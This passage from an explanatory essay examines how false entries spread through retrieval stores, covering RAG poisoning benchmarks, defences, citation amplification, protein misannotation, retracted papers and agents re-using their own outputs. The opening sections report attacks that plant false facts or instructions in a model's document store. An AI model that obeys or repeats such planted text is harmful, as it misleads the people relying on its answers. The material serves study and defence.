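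The extra texts also create work. If the shop states its returns period in ten places and then changes it, someone has to find and correct all ten. Any they miss will become stale entries that support one another.

### Other models, designs and defences

The benchmark used Natural Questions to test ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. All ten were vulnerable. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 54% to 76% of questions, and the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 79% to 95%.

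Zhang, Xin and colleagues describe Claude as markedly more resistant than the other models. The difference is clearer for planted instructions than for planted facts. An attack that told the model what to answer succeeded on 65% of questions with Claude and 83% to 94% with the other models. PoisonedRAG, which only supplies false information, succeeded on 56% with Claude and 54% with GPT-4o. Training a model to ignore commands in documents evidently doesn't teach it to doubt false information in them.

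More elaborate RAG designs offered some protection, but not reliably. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on two systems that check the quality of what they retrieve, and it still succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions. Against an agent that searched in several steps, it succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

The benchmark covers six designs and finds that planted texts written for a simple system often work on complex ones too. The most resistant systems were those that don't search for every question. One of them, FLARE, skips retrieval when it seems unnecessary, so it retrieves fewer planted texts. Skipping retrieval works only if the model can answer without the store, which the shop's assistant can't. Attacks were also less effective in conversations where the system rewrote each question using earlier messages, because the rewritten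 question matched the planted text less closely.

The defences varied even more. The table shows four of the seven on Natural Questions.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeded | CorruptRAG succeeded | Correct answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 4% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 4% |
| Removing unnatural-looking text | 60% | 89% | 4% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 46% |
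| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 70% |

Removing unnatural text does almost nothing because the planted texts read like ordinary prose. RobustRAG, which answers from passages separately and then combines the results, prevented most false answers, but in more than a quarter of cases it gave neither the false answer nor the correct one. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system, did best by a wide margin. Zhang, Xin and colleagues still consider its protection limited across the benchmark as a whole. Its results here also come from a test with several planted texts per question, so they don't show how well it would detect just one.

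Asking a language model to spot planted documents can do more harm than good. In the one-document tests on Natural Questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that such a detector flagged 95% of documents containing planted instructions, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's documents. It also flagged 20% of genuine documents, twice the rate for CorruptRAG's.

### Getting the document into the store

All of these experiments begin with the false document already in the store. A sceptic could fairly object that this is the hardest part for a real attacker. If $p_w$ is the probability that an attempt to plant a document succeeds and the document stays in the store until somebody asks the question, the probability of a wrong answer is

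$$P = p_w\, r\, a$$

The published success rates measure only $r \times a$. If that product is 0.8 but only one attempt in 20 gets a document into the store, each attempt has a 4% chance of causing a wrong answer.

Researchers often argue that many stores accept text from strangers. Wikipedia is one example, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues also mention Reddit. A company that indexes its customers' uploads lets every customer add text to its store. For private stores, Zou and colleagues suggest that insiders could add the text. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

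This reply shows that write access is often possible, but not that it is easy. A false edit to Wikipedia must survive until somebody copies the page into a store, and editors often repair damage quickly. A new web page must rank high enough in a search engine for the model to see it. The experiments skip that step by adding the document directly to the index. Lu and colleagues state that their study does not examine whether a particular system would give an attacker access. Chang and colleagues leave private stores with strict access controls for future work.

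The objection is therefore strongest for a store like the shop's handbook, which only employees can change. But restricting who can edit doesn't protect against honest mistakes, because the people who make them already have permission.

### Outside the laboratory

The experiments used research systems, not live products. Lu and colleagues state that they submitted no planted documents to public search engines or commercial systems. Zou and colleagues attacked a Wikipedia chatbot that they had built from a 2018 copy of the site. Evidence about products the public uses therefore has to come from incidents.

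The best-known public case involved no attacker. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which shows a generated answer above ordinary search results, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The apparent source was a joke posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier. Google acknowledged the mistake later that month and said it had limited the use of posts by ordinary users in answers where those posts could mislead people.

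The joke had been harmless for a decade because people who saw it on Reddit could tell it was a joke. The generated answer repeated the advice without the context that made this clear. This happened without anyone disguising the post as an update or inventing an institution to endorse it.

An incident like this proves that a live system can turn one person's post into advice, but it doesn't show how often that happens. People share absurd answers and have no reason to share ordinary ones, so an answer that gave the wrong deadline for returning a purchase would probably attract no attention. Estimating the rate would require a representative sample of questions, the sources behind each answer, and a count of the false pages that the system retrieved but did not repeat.

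## When readers write: how an error acquires copies

So far, every wrong answer has come from one bad passage in the shop's handbook, and correcting that passage ends the repetition. The error is copied when a reader's output becomes a new entry. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 90 days, and an employee pastes the reply into the shop's page of common questions, which the assistant also searches. The store now contains the wrong number twice, and correcting the handbook fixes only one entry.

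The new entry is a descendant of the old one, meaning it came from an answer or action that the old entry influenced. Here an employee copied the error, but software can also do so through write-back, where a system stores a model's output as an entry that later questions can retrieve. Researchers have only recently begun to test this kind of copying with language models. People have copied errors between records for much longer, and a few studies measured how far the errors spread.

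### The reproduction number

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For a store, the reproduction number R is the average number of new bad entries that one bad entry causes while it remains there:

$$R = n\, r\, a\, c$$

As before, nr is the number of times the system reads the entry and a is the adoption rate. The new term, c, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes a new entry.

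If the system reads an entry 40 times, a is 0.6 and c is 0.02, the entry causes 24 wrong answers and R is 0.48. Each new entry then causes 0.48 more on average, and so on, which gives a sum with a finite total whenever R is below 1:

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R}$$

With R at 0.48, the expected total is about 1.9 bad entries, including the original. If c rises from 0.02 to 0.05, R becomes 1.2 and the expected total grows without limit.

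| Rounds of copying | Expected total entries, R = 0.48 | Expected total entries, R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 225 |

These are averages, and single cases vary a lot. If every read has the same independent chance of producing a copy, 62% of bad entries with an R of 0.48 never produce one. Even at an R of 1.2, where runaway growth is possible, the copying dies out by itself about two times in three.

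A popular entry needs very little copying to push R above 1. The shop's typo causes 3,240 wrong answers in a month, so R passes 1 if more than one in 3,240 of those answers becomes an entry. Correcting the typo sooner also lowers R, because it leaves less time for the entry to be read.

### Copies compete for the same questions

The formula assumes that every copy gets its own 40 reads. This is unlikely within one store, because customers don't ask about returns more often when more passages mention them. The copies also compete for the same k places in the prompt.

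Suppose customers ask 40 relevant questions a month, the system retrieves five passages for each, and copies of the error always rank highest. The model repeats the error 60% of the time when one of the five passages contains it and 95% of the time when all five do. As before, 5% of wrong answers become new entries.

| Bad entries in the store | Wrong answers a month | New bad entries a month | New bad entries per existing one |
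|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 38 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 38 | 1.9 | 0.04 |

Once copies fill the prompt, wrong answers level off at 38 a month. If nobody removes anything, the number of bad entries in the store then grows linearly, by about two a month. If each entry disappears after a month, the store will hold fewer than two bad ones on average, even though R started at 1.2. R is therefore useful for predicting whether an isolated error will start to spread, but it is a poor guide to how many wrong answers that error will eventually cause.

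The limit rises when copies match new questions. An answer about exchanging a gift might repeat the 90 days and then match questions about gifts that the handbook passage never matched. A copy in somebody else's store also reaches the people who use that store.

People copy correct entries too. If they copy good and bad entries equally often, and accurately, the share of bad ones stays the same on average. Copying raises that share when people copy bad entries more often than good ones, or when the copying introduces mistakes. Both have happened in scientific records.

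### Copies that look like independent sources

Suppose the shop's manager can't remember whether customers have 30 days or 90 and thinks the two equally likely. She looks for documents, each of which gives the right figure nine times in ten and the other figure otherwise. One document that gives 90 days should make her 90% sure of that figure. Three independent documents that all give 90 days should make her 99.9% sure. But if employees copied two of them from the third, the copies add no evidence, so she should still be 90% sure.

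This false corroboration is harder to notice than several readers relying on one passage, because the store actually contains three documents. Comparing them with each other won't reveal the error.

Repetition affects language models as well. In the PoisonedRAG tests, PaLM 2 gave the false answer about twice as often when all five retrieved texts supported it as when only one did. An attacker wrote those texts to persuade, so copies of an honest mistake would probably do less damage, but they would still take the place of correct passages among the retrieved texts.

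One well-documented case began on Wikipedia in February 2012. After a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned his class not to use the site as a source, students edited its article on electric toasters to say that their classmate Alan MacMasters had invented the toaster in 1893. Various people and companies had actually developed its features between 1890 and 1920. In 2013, one of the students added a biography of the fictitious inventor and embellished it over the following years. Several newspapers and organisations repeated the story, so anyone who doubted Wikipedia could find the same claim in a newspaper that had got it from Wikipedia. The hoax came to light in July 2022.

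In a similar prank in Brazil in 2010, two lawyers wrote a Portuguese Wikipedia article about an imaginary jurist to trick an intern. A decision of the Rio de Janeiro Court of Justice later cited him, as did a documentary and an undergraduate thesis. The page disappeared in 2016, after a news site reported the hoax.

We learn of cases like these because somebody uncovers them, so we can't use them to estimate how often such loops occur. For that, researchers need a set of records they can examine completely.

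### A belief that grew without new data

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined nearly all the biomedical papers on one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the English-language papers in PubMed up to October 2007 and found 242 that discussed the claim, with 675 citations supporting their statements.

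Very few of those papers contained relevant data. Four influential ones, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six others weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories that had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands of fibres.

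Greenberg uses "amplification" for the growth of a belief through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636. Supportive citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through their references, grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

The sevenfold rise in citations is a better measure of how much copying took place than the larger growth in paths, because paths multiply much faster than papers do. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 40 two-step paths from the ten papers to the experiments. The paths are more useful for finding where the claim passed from one paper to the next. One review, with no new data, lay on 63% of them, and four reviews from one research group lay on 95%.

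Some of the copying also made the claim stronger. Two early papers had suggested that β amyloid might build up before other damage appeared, and later papers cited them as if this were an established fact. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea led to papers that contained no statement about the timing. A copy can therefore be worse than the original entry if it leaves out a qualifier such as "may".

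To test whether selective citation could explain the claim's dominance, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities under a method search engines use to find influential web pages, so the contrary evidence could have competed if people had cited it.

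Greenberg did no experiments on whether the claim was true, so his results concern the strength of the belief, not its accuracy. Classifying citations also takes judgement, and a second researcher checked only 17% of the papers, though these included all those with data. The copying was still going on when his data ended. No paper had refuted the critical findings, but other authors had left them out, as they mostly did in nine funded grant proposals he also examined.

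*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis that found a similar pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies' authors mostly cited one another, and an article that questioned whether the surgery worked got only two citations. The analysts were sceptics who called the other side "believers", so they were hardly neutral about which literature to examine.

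### Labels copied from one protein to another

Copying is standard procedure in protein databases. Scientists can read a protein's sequence much faster than they can test what the protein does, so software usually gives a new protein the label of a similar one. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 214,000 proteins in the UniProt database had a specific enzyme label in 2017, but only about 7,000 of those labels were based on experimental evidence.

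This sort of copying can create errors as well as spread them. Two proteins with similar sequences may do different jobs, so a label that is right for one can be wrong for the other. The mislabelled protein may then supply the label for a third. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005), Gilks, Audit and colleagues call the results chains of misannotation. The paper extends their 2002 probability model of these chains from a simple database to databases arranged in levels.

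A much simpler calculation than theirs gives an idea of how the errors build up. Let f be the share of new proteins that scientists label by experiment, always correctly. Let e be the chance that software turns a correct label into a wrong one by copying it to the wrong protein. If copied errors stay wrong and nobody corrects anything, the share of wrong labels x settles where

$$x = (1-f)\,\bigl[x + (1-x)\,e\bigr], \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{(1-f)\,e}{f + e - fe}$$

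If f is 3.3%, as in the UniProt figures, a copying error rate of 1% eventually makes 23% of labels wrong, and a rate of 5% makes 60% wrong. Both shares would be lower if the software gave priority to tested proteins when copying, because the chains of copies would be shorter.

The measured error rates are similar. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 database entries labelled as members of 37 well-studied enzyme families. They compared each entry's sequence with experimental findings on its supposed family, including which parts the enzyme needs to work. The table gives the average share of wrong labels in three databases that rely mainly on software, for three of the six larger groups that contain these families.

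| Group | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

The rate of wrong labels averaged over 60% in the worst group. In Swiss-Prot, whose curators check entries by hand, it was close to zero for most families. Hardly any of the relevant sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

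Schnoes and colleagues think copying was a major cause, but they couldn't trace it directly because the databases didn't record where each label came from. Their evidence is that proteins mislabelled early were often joined by similar proteins with the same mistake. One protein was labelled "mandelate racemase" although its sequence matched a different enzyme, and 11 close relatives had the same label. The enzyme families in the study were unusually hard to label because each had relatives with different functions, so the percentages don't apply to proteins in general.

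Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, compared the error rates of labels that people had assigned in different ways. They added artificial errors to a database at known rates, measured how much this reduced the agreement between similar sequences, and used the results to infer the original error rate. They estimated that 49% of labels based on similarity were wrong, against 13% to 18% of the others. Some of that gap may arise because people rely on similarity for the proteins they know least about.

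A spelling mistake provides clearer evidence of copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 protein entries with the description "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Of these proteins, 62 fall into eight families with similar sequences, as expected if software had copied the description between related proteins. The shop's typo couldn't be traced this way, because many documents contain a 90 for legitimate reasons.

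*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2007) describes a program that put an enzyme in the wrong class with a calculated probability of 1, even though the enzyme was already labelled correctly. The program had relied on a very similar protein whose label was wrong. The researchers discovered the wrong label by reading the publication it was based on, and the database's experts then corrected that protein's entry.

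Corrections like that are rare. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the mislabelled entries in GenBank NR, only three had been corrected. Because that database is an archive, only the people who submitted an entry can change its label. Copies make correction even harder, because an error may need fixing in many records and several databases at once, often with no note of which record copied which (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*).

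Errors can therefore last a long time. Pop and colleagues mention a mistake about one set of enzymes that dates from the 1990s and persisted for more than 20 years. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes a laboratory test of 122 proteins from another enzyme class, several of which had a different function from the one on their label. The researchers inferred from sequence comparisons that at least 78% of the class might be mislabelled.

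Biologists have nevertheless made enormous progress with these databases. Pop and colleagues conclude that the errors seem to have had limited effect overall, perhaps because they cancel out, correct data outweigh them, or scientists run follow-up experiments before relying on a label. They add that such experiments are expensive and that few people have tried to measure the harm. The shop's customers have no comparable check except trying to return a coat on day 60.

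### Citing papers after retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper available with a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. In principle, this should stop the copying. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed and 169,434 citations to them. Of the 13,252 post-retraction citations whose surrounding text they could read, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Otherwise, authors cited the papers much as they had before the retraction.

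Most authors also cite retracted work approvingly. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, classified the citations in 238 documents that cited papers retracted in 2014. The vast majority were positive, even when the paper had been retracted for fabricated data. But they chose only retracted papers with more than ten recent citations, so their sample excludes papers that people had stopped citing.

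*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers one field, research on small molecules that might help diagnose disease. Of the 792 retracted papers that had any citations, 621 were cited at least once after retraction, and 238 were cited more often after it than before. Quick retraction may explain some of those 238, because it leaves a paper little time to be cited beforehand.

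Citing a retracted paper doesn't prove that an author copied its false finding. Some authors may cite the paper only for a method or background, and others may have finished writing before the retraction. Still, a reader who meets the finding in a later paper will usually see no warning, because the retraction notice is on the original paper.

Hsiao and Schneider found that citations to old retracted papers eventually died out. But citations to sound papers also tend to fade as newer work replaces them, so the papers' age may have done more than the retraction notices to stop the copying.

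## What happens when models retrieve their own output

An agent that saves its own work can repeat its errors. It finishes a task, stores a record of what it did, and retrieves that record as an example when a similar task comes up. If it got the earlier task wrong, the example is wrong too. The same loop can run more slowly through the web, when people publish articles that a model wrote and the model later finds them with its search tool.

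Experiments on these loops have measured whether answers become more alike and whether they become less accurate. Either change can happen without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Three agents that learn from their own records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested agents that do different kinds of work. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, another predicts the path a self-driving car should take, and a third identifies attacks on internet-connected devices from their network traffic. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent began with 100 or 180 records in memory and attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four past records as examples for each task.

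The researchers compared four rules for adding new records. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

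Storing everything gave the worst result on all three jobs, though on network attacks the difference was only about three tasks in 1,200, which could be chance. On patient records, the agent that stored everything got 87% of its tasks wrong, so most of what it saved was a bad example. The fixed memory for that job held only correct examples.

A memory can apparently contain many errors and still help. When a language model did the checking on patient records, the agent added 1,781 records to its memory but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the added records must have been wrong. Yet the agent got nearly twice as many questions right as it did with the fixed memory. The check was crude, since it kept any task the agent marked as finished, but it presumably removed the most obvious failures.

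The strict check represents a human reviewer, but Xiong and colleagues simulated the reviewer by comparing each result with the known answer. Real reviewers would miss some errors, and a shop that needs an assistant to look up answers wouldn't already have all the correct ones to compare against.

The quality of the judge mattered just as much when the agents also removed records that had led to poor results. Removing records raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the correct answers were the guide. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model was the judge, probably because the model sometimes removed useful records.

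### The same examples without the errors

Storing everything might do harm for reasons other than errors, such as a larger memory returning correct but unhelpful examples. Xiong and colleagues therefore repeated the driving test, giving the agent the same past examples for each task but with each predicted path replaced by the correct one. Any difference between the two versions must come from mistakes in the stored paths.

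The versions with errors did worse from the start. When the agent stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap widened as the agent did more tasks, as one would expect if each mistake produced further mistakes. With the strict check, the gap gradually closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

In a related test, the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting memory and let it store nothing new. Its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks. Bad records therefore hurt performance even when they aren't copied into new ones, so the widening gap in the main test is better evidence of copying than the low scores are.

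The agents followed their records most closely when a new task resembled a recorded one. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they also observed it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A growing memory is more likely to contain a close match for any new task, so the agent copies more closely as the memory grows. This improves the agent's work unless the match is wrong, in which case the agent repeats the error.

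The comparison without errors covers only the driving agent, whose predicted paths are always at least slightly off. These small deviations can add up over many tasks. The shop's 90-day figure can't drift this way, but an assistant that stored its past replies could still retrieve one and repeat it.

### From a rule to an action and back to a rule

Many agents also store general rules they worked out from past attempts, since a rule is shorter than a full record and easier to reuse. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistake in such a rule can reappear in a new rule.

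Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has stored a rule to look for the microwave in the cupboards. It follows the rule, opens every cupboard and runs out of time. Later it reviews the record of that attempt and writes a new rule to open the cupboards more quickly. The new rule repeats the old mistake, even if the agent never looked at the old rule while writing it. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, to distinguish it from retrieving and following the old rule again. Deleting the old rule may therefore not remove the mistake.

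As a remedy, they propose storing what happened but not the conclusions drawn from it. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar attempts, writes advice if that seems worthwhile, and discards it afterwards. They compared this with a version that saved the advice for later tasks. After ten rounds of practice, they tested both versions on tasks the agents had not practised.

| Model and tasks | Success when the agent discarded its advice | Success when it kept it |
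|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice helped in all four cases, and it helped the weaker model much more. But the comparison doesn't show that errors reproduced themselves, because stored advice could also do harm if the agent reused it directly or if it suited one task and not the next.

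Another test suggests that errors are only part of the problem. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before the agent could store it. This raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored rules. But giving the approved rules to the agent that normally discards its advice lowered that agent's success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

The paper's title is also a little too strong, since every kind of memory beat having none on average. Across three models and three sets of tasks, agents with no memory succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only rules, 53.5% for those that stored only records of their attempts, and 59.9% for those that used the temporary advice. However, on a set of science tasks, Llama-4-Scout did worse with both rules and records (7.2%) than with no memory (9.4%).

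Storing every attempt helped these agents but harmed those tested by Xiong and colleagues. However, the baseline for these agents was no memory, while Xiong and colleagues' baseline was a small collection of good examples. The agents that did best in the later study also stored whether each attempt had succeeded, so they could imitate their successes and treat their failures as warnings. The shop's assistant has no such label, and a conversation in which it tells a customer "90 days" looks like a success because the customer thanks it and leaves.

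### Exposure, generation and admission

Wang and colleagues split the cycle into three probabilities that apply to a single occasion when an agent reads some past records and writes a new rule from them.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q | Exposure | The probability that the agent made at least one of those records while it had a bad rule in its prompt |
| α | Generation | The probability that the new rule is bad, given that exposure |
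| η | Admission | The probability that the system stores the new rule, given that it is bad and the exposure occurred |

The probability that all three happen is their product:

$$\Pr(\text{exposed, bad and stored}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't require the three steps to be independent. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, the chance that the agent stores a bad rule after such exposure is 10%. The total chance of storing one is at least this high, because the agent can also write a bad rule from records that no bad rule has affected.

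The formula shows where someone could interrupt the cycle. Excluding every record made under a bad rule brings q to zero, and rejecting every bad rule before storage brings η to zero. An agent that stores no rules also has an η of zero, but its records can still carry the effects of bad advice into later tasks.

Wang and colleagues warn that α is neither a causal effect nor a growth factor. Suppose the shop's assistant writes rules from its past conversations, and 40% of the rules it writes after exposure to a bad rule give customers 90 days. The handbook still contains the typo, so perhaps 40% of the assistant's rules would give 90 days even without that exposure. In that case, α is 0.4 although the old rule caused none of the new bad rules.

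The growth in bad rules depends on how often the agent draws on records made under each one. Suppose the old rule actually causes the new ones, with α at 0.4 and η at 0.5. If the agent uses the old rule's records in one attempt to write a new rule, the old rule produces 0.2 new bad rules on average. If it uses them in ten attempts, the average is two. The reproduction number from the previous section is this average, so unlike α, which is a probability, it can exceed 1.

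### Do bad rules have bad descendants?

Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in their logs. They flagged a rule as bad if test tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then identified each new rule's parents, the stored rules that were in the agent's prompt when it made the records behind the new rule. In most of the six combinations of model and tasks, rules with at least one flagged parent were flagged more often than rules with none. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

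That gap is very large, but it is weak evidence. The paper reports no group sizes for these comparisons, and it states that the totals were not recalculated for the current version or checked against the detailed logs. Difficult tasks could also produce the same pattern without any inheritance. If an agent retrieves both an old rule and its descendant mainly for hard tasks, both will have low success rates and be flagged.

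The flags are also unreliable, because a rule needed only three retrievals to qualify. If half of all tasks succeed regardless, a harmless rule retrieved three times has a 50% chance of being followed by at most one success, which would be enough to flag it.

A cleaner test in the same paper used pairs of rules, one right and one wrong, that GPT-5.5 had written in advance. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with the right ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is only about one task. The agent wrote no new rules afterwards, so the test measured only the immediate effect of a bad rule. Nobody has yet planted a bad rule and traced the later rules derived from it to measure how often the full cycle occurs.

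These studies also assume that the system correctly records what happened. The HaluMem benchmark, described earlier, separately checks whether a memory system extracts the right facts from a conversation, updates them properly and answers correctly from them, so its results can distinguish a bad write from a bad read. In the example where the system saved "Mark" after the user said "Joseph", the model could reproduce the stored name accurately and still be wrong. Checking only the final answer would not show which step had failed.

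### Articles that come back through search

On the web, a person usually has to publish a model's answer before the model can retrieve it. Druck and Smith simulated this process in *RAG Collapse* (2026) with 1,019 questions. More than eight in ten were requests to compare named things, such as the best restaurants in a city, and the rest were open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The simulation began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question in January 2026.

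In each round, a model answered the question ten times from its sources. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the content, and the researchers added the articles to its sources. They did this in three ways. The table shows how many questions ended in what they call collapse with GPT-5.2 Chat. A comparison question collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and an open question collapsed when every pair of answers they checked had essentially the same meaning.

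| Simulation | What changed each round | Rounds | Comparisons collapsed | Open questions collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replaced every source | 10 | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | One new article replaced one original source | 20 | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | One new article joined a pool, from which a search tool chose ten excerpts | 30 | 77.2% | 75.4% |

At the start, 2% to 3% of the comparisons and 21% to 32% of the open questions already met these definitions. Across all 1,528 simulations, including further runs with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share in collapse rose from about 8% at the start to 79.6% (1,216) at the end. The answers didn't collapse when the researchers added no new articles.

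One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had appeared in half the original answers was in all ten, and another who had often appeared was gone. When the researchers repeated the simulation nine times, different names remained each time, so chance partly determined which ones did.

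Being popular at the start helped an item survive but did not guarantee that it would. About 7% to 10% of the items that appeared in every answer at first had disappeared by the end, including the video game *Half-Life*.

### How much one article can do

The answers began to converge after a single new article. By the second round of Replace One, one of the model's five to ten sources was an article it had written, and 22.8% of comparisons had collapsed. When the model had written all the sources, 28.7% had collapsed. For open questions, the figures were 50.9% with one such article and 64.9% with all of them.

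The models also cited their own articles far more often than other sources. In that second round, GPT-5.2 Chat cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages (identified with the detection program GPTZero) 9.4% of the time, and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. Being AI-written therefore made little difference in itself to how often a page was cited.

Measured differences in quality don't fully explain why the model cited its own articles more often than the originals. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score each source on eight qualities. The model's own articles scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question, and tied with the originals on accuracy. But among the 193 sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the originals. In a statistical model that adjusted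 for all eight scores, being the model's own work added about 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate.

This looks like a preference for the model's own text, as earlier research on models that grade answers would predict, but it could also come from the article's content. The model wrote the article by answering the same question from the same sources, so the article supports more of its next answer than any original page does. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the content or the style attracts the model. To separate the two, they suggest adding an article with a different answer, or giving one model the articles of another.

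If models favour their own style, they might accept any false statement they had once phrased themselves, but if they favour content that matches what they would say anyway, an article that contradicted them would have no special advantage. For the shop, the result could be the same either way, because an article based on the assistant's reply has both the assistant's style and its 90-day figure.

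### When accuracy holds but the evidence disappears

*RAG Collapse* leaves out factual questions because answers to a question with one correct answer should be alike. It therefore measures loss of variety and can't show whether the answers became less accurate. An older simulation measured both the similarity of the retrieved texts and the accuracy of the answers.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, took 200 factual questions from each of four public sets. GPT-3.5 and four open models answered every question, and the researchers added the answers to the store as new documents. They repeated this for ten rounds. The open models are now obsolete, but the way the loop developed is still instructive.

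The first batch of answers, which the models wrote without retrieval, usually made searches more successful. With keyword search on one question set, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Over the following rounds, this measure fell by an average of about 20% on the two question sets reported in most detail, but the models answered about as many questions correctly as before.

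Chen and colleagues explain the contrast by looking at right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At first, the top five results contain a correct text for all 60 of those questions and for 20 of the 40 it gets wrong, so retrieval accuracy is 80%. As the model's answers accumulate, the results fill with correct texts for the questions it gets right, and with wrong texts for the other 40. Retrieval accuracy drops to 60%, but the model still gets 60 questions right.

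By the tenth round, the real results had nearly reached this state. The top five retrieved texts almost always contained the correct answer when the model was right, and almost never when it was wrong. The retrieved texts had become more alike in wording, and the model's answers switched between right and wrong on under 1% of questions from one round to the next.

The loop had therefore entrenched existing errors without adding many new ones. At first, a user who checked the sources behind a wrong answer would have had a fair chance of finding the right answer, but later almost none. A better model might also have trouble correcting the error if it had to rely on the same search results.

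### When the added articles are accurate

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what happens when someone floods a store with generated articles. They took ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 factual questions, then added 20 generated documents per question, one at a time, until two-thirds of the documents were generated.

A small model wrote two kinds of articles. For the first, it combined the original pages into articles designed to rank well in search. For the second, it wrote plausible articles without using those pages, then replaced correct facts with false ones. The table shows the share of generated articles among the top ten results at the end, and the accuracy of the answers at the start and the end.

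| Added documents and search method | Generated share of top ten | Accurate at the start | Accurate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised, keyword search | 81% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Search-optimised, ranked by a language model | 80% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Misleading, keyword search | 19% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Misleading, ranked by a language model | 0.1% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

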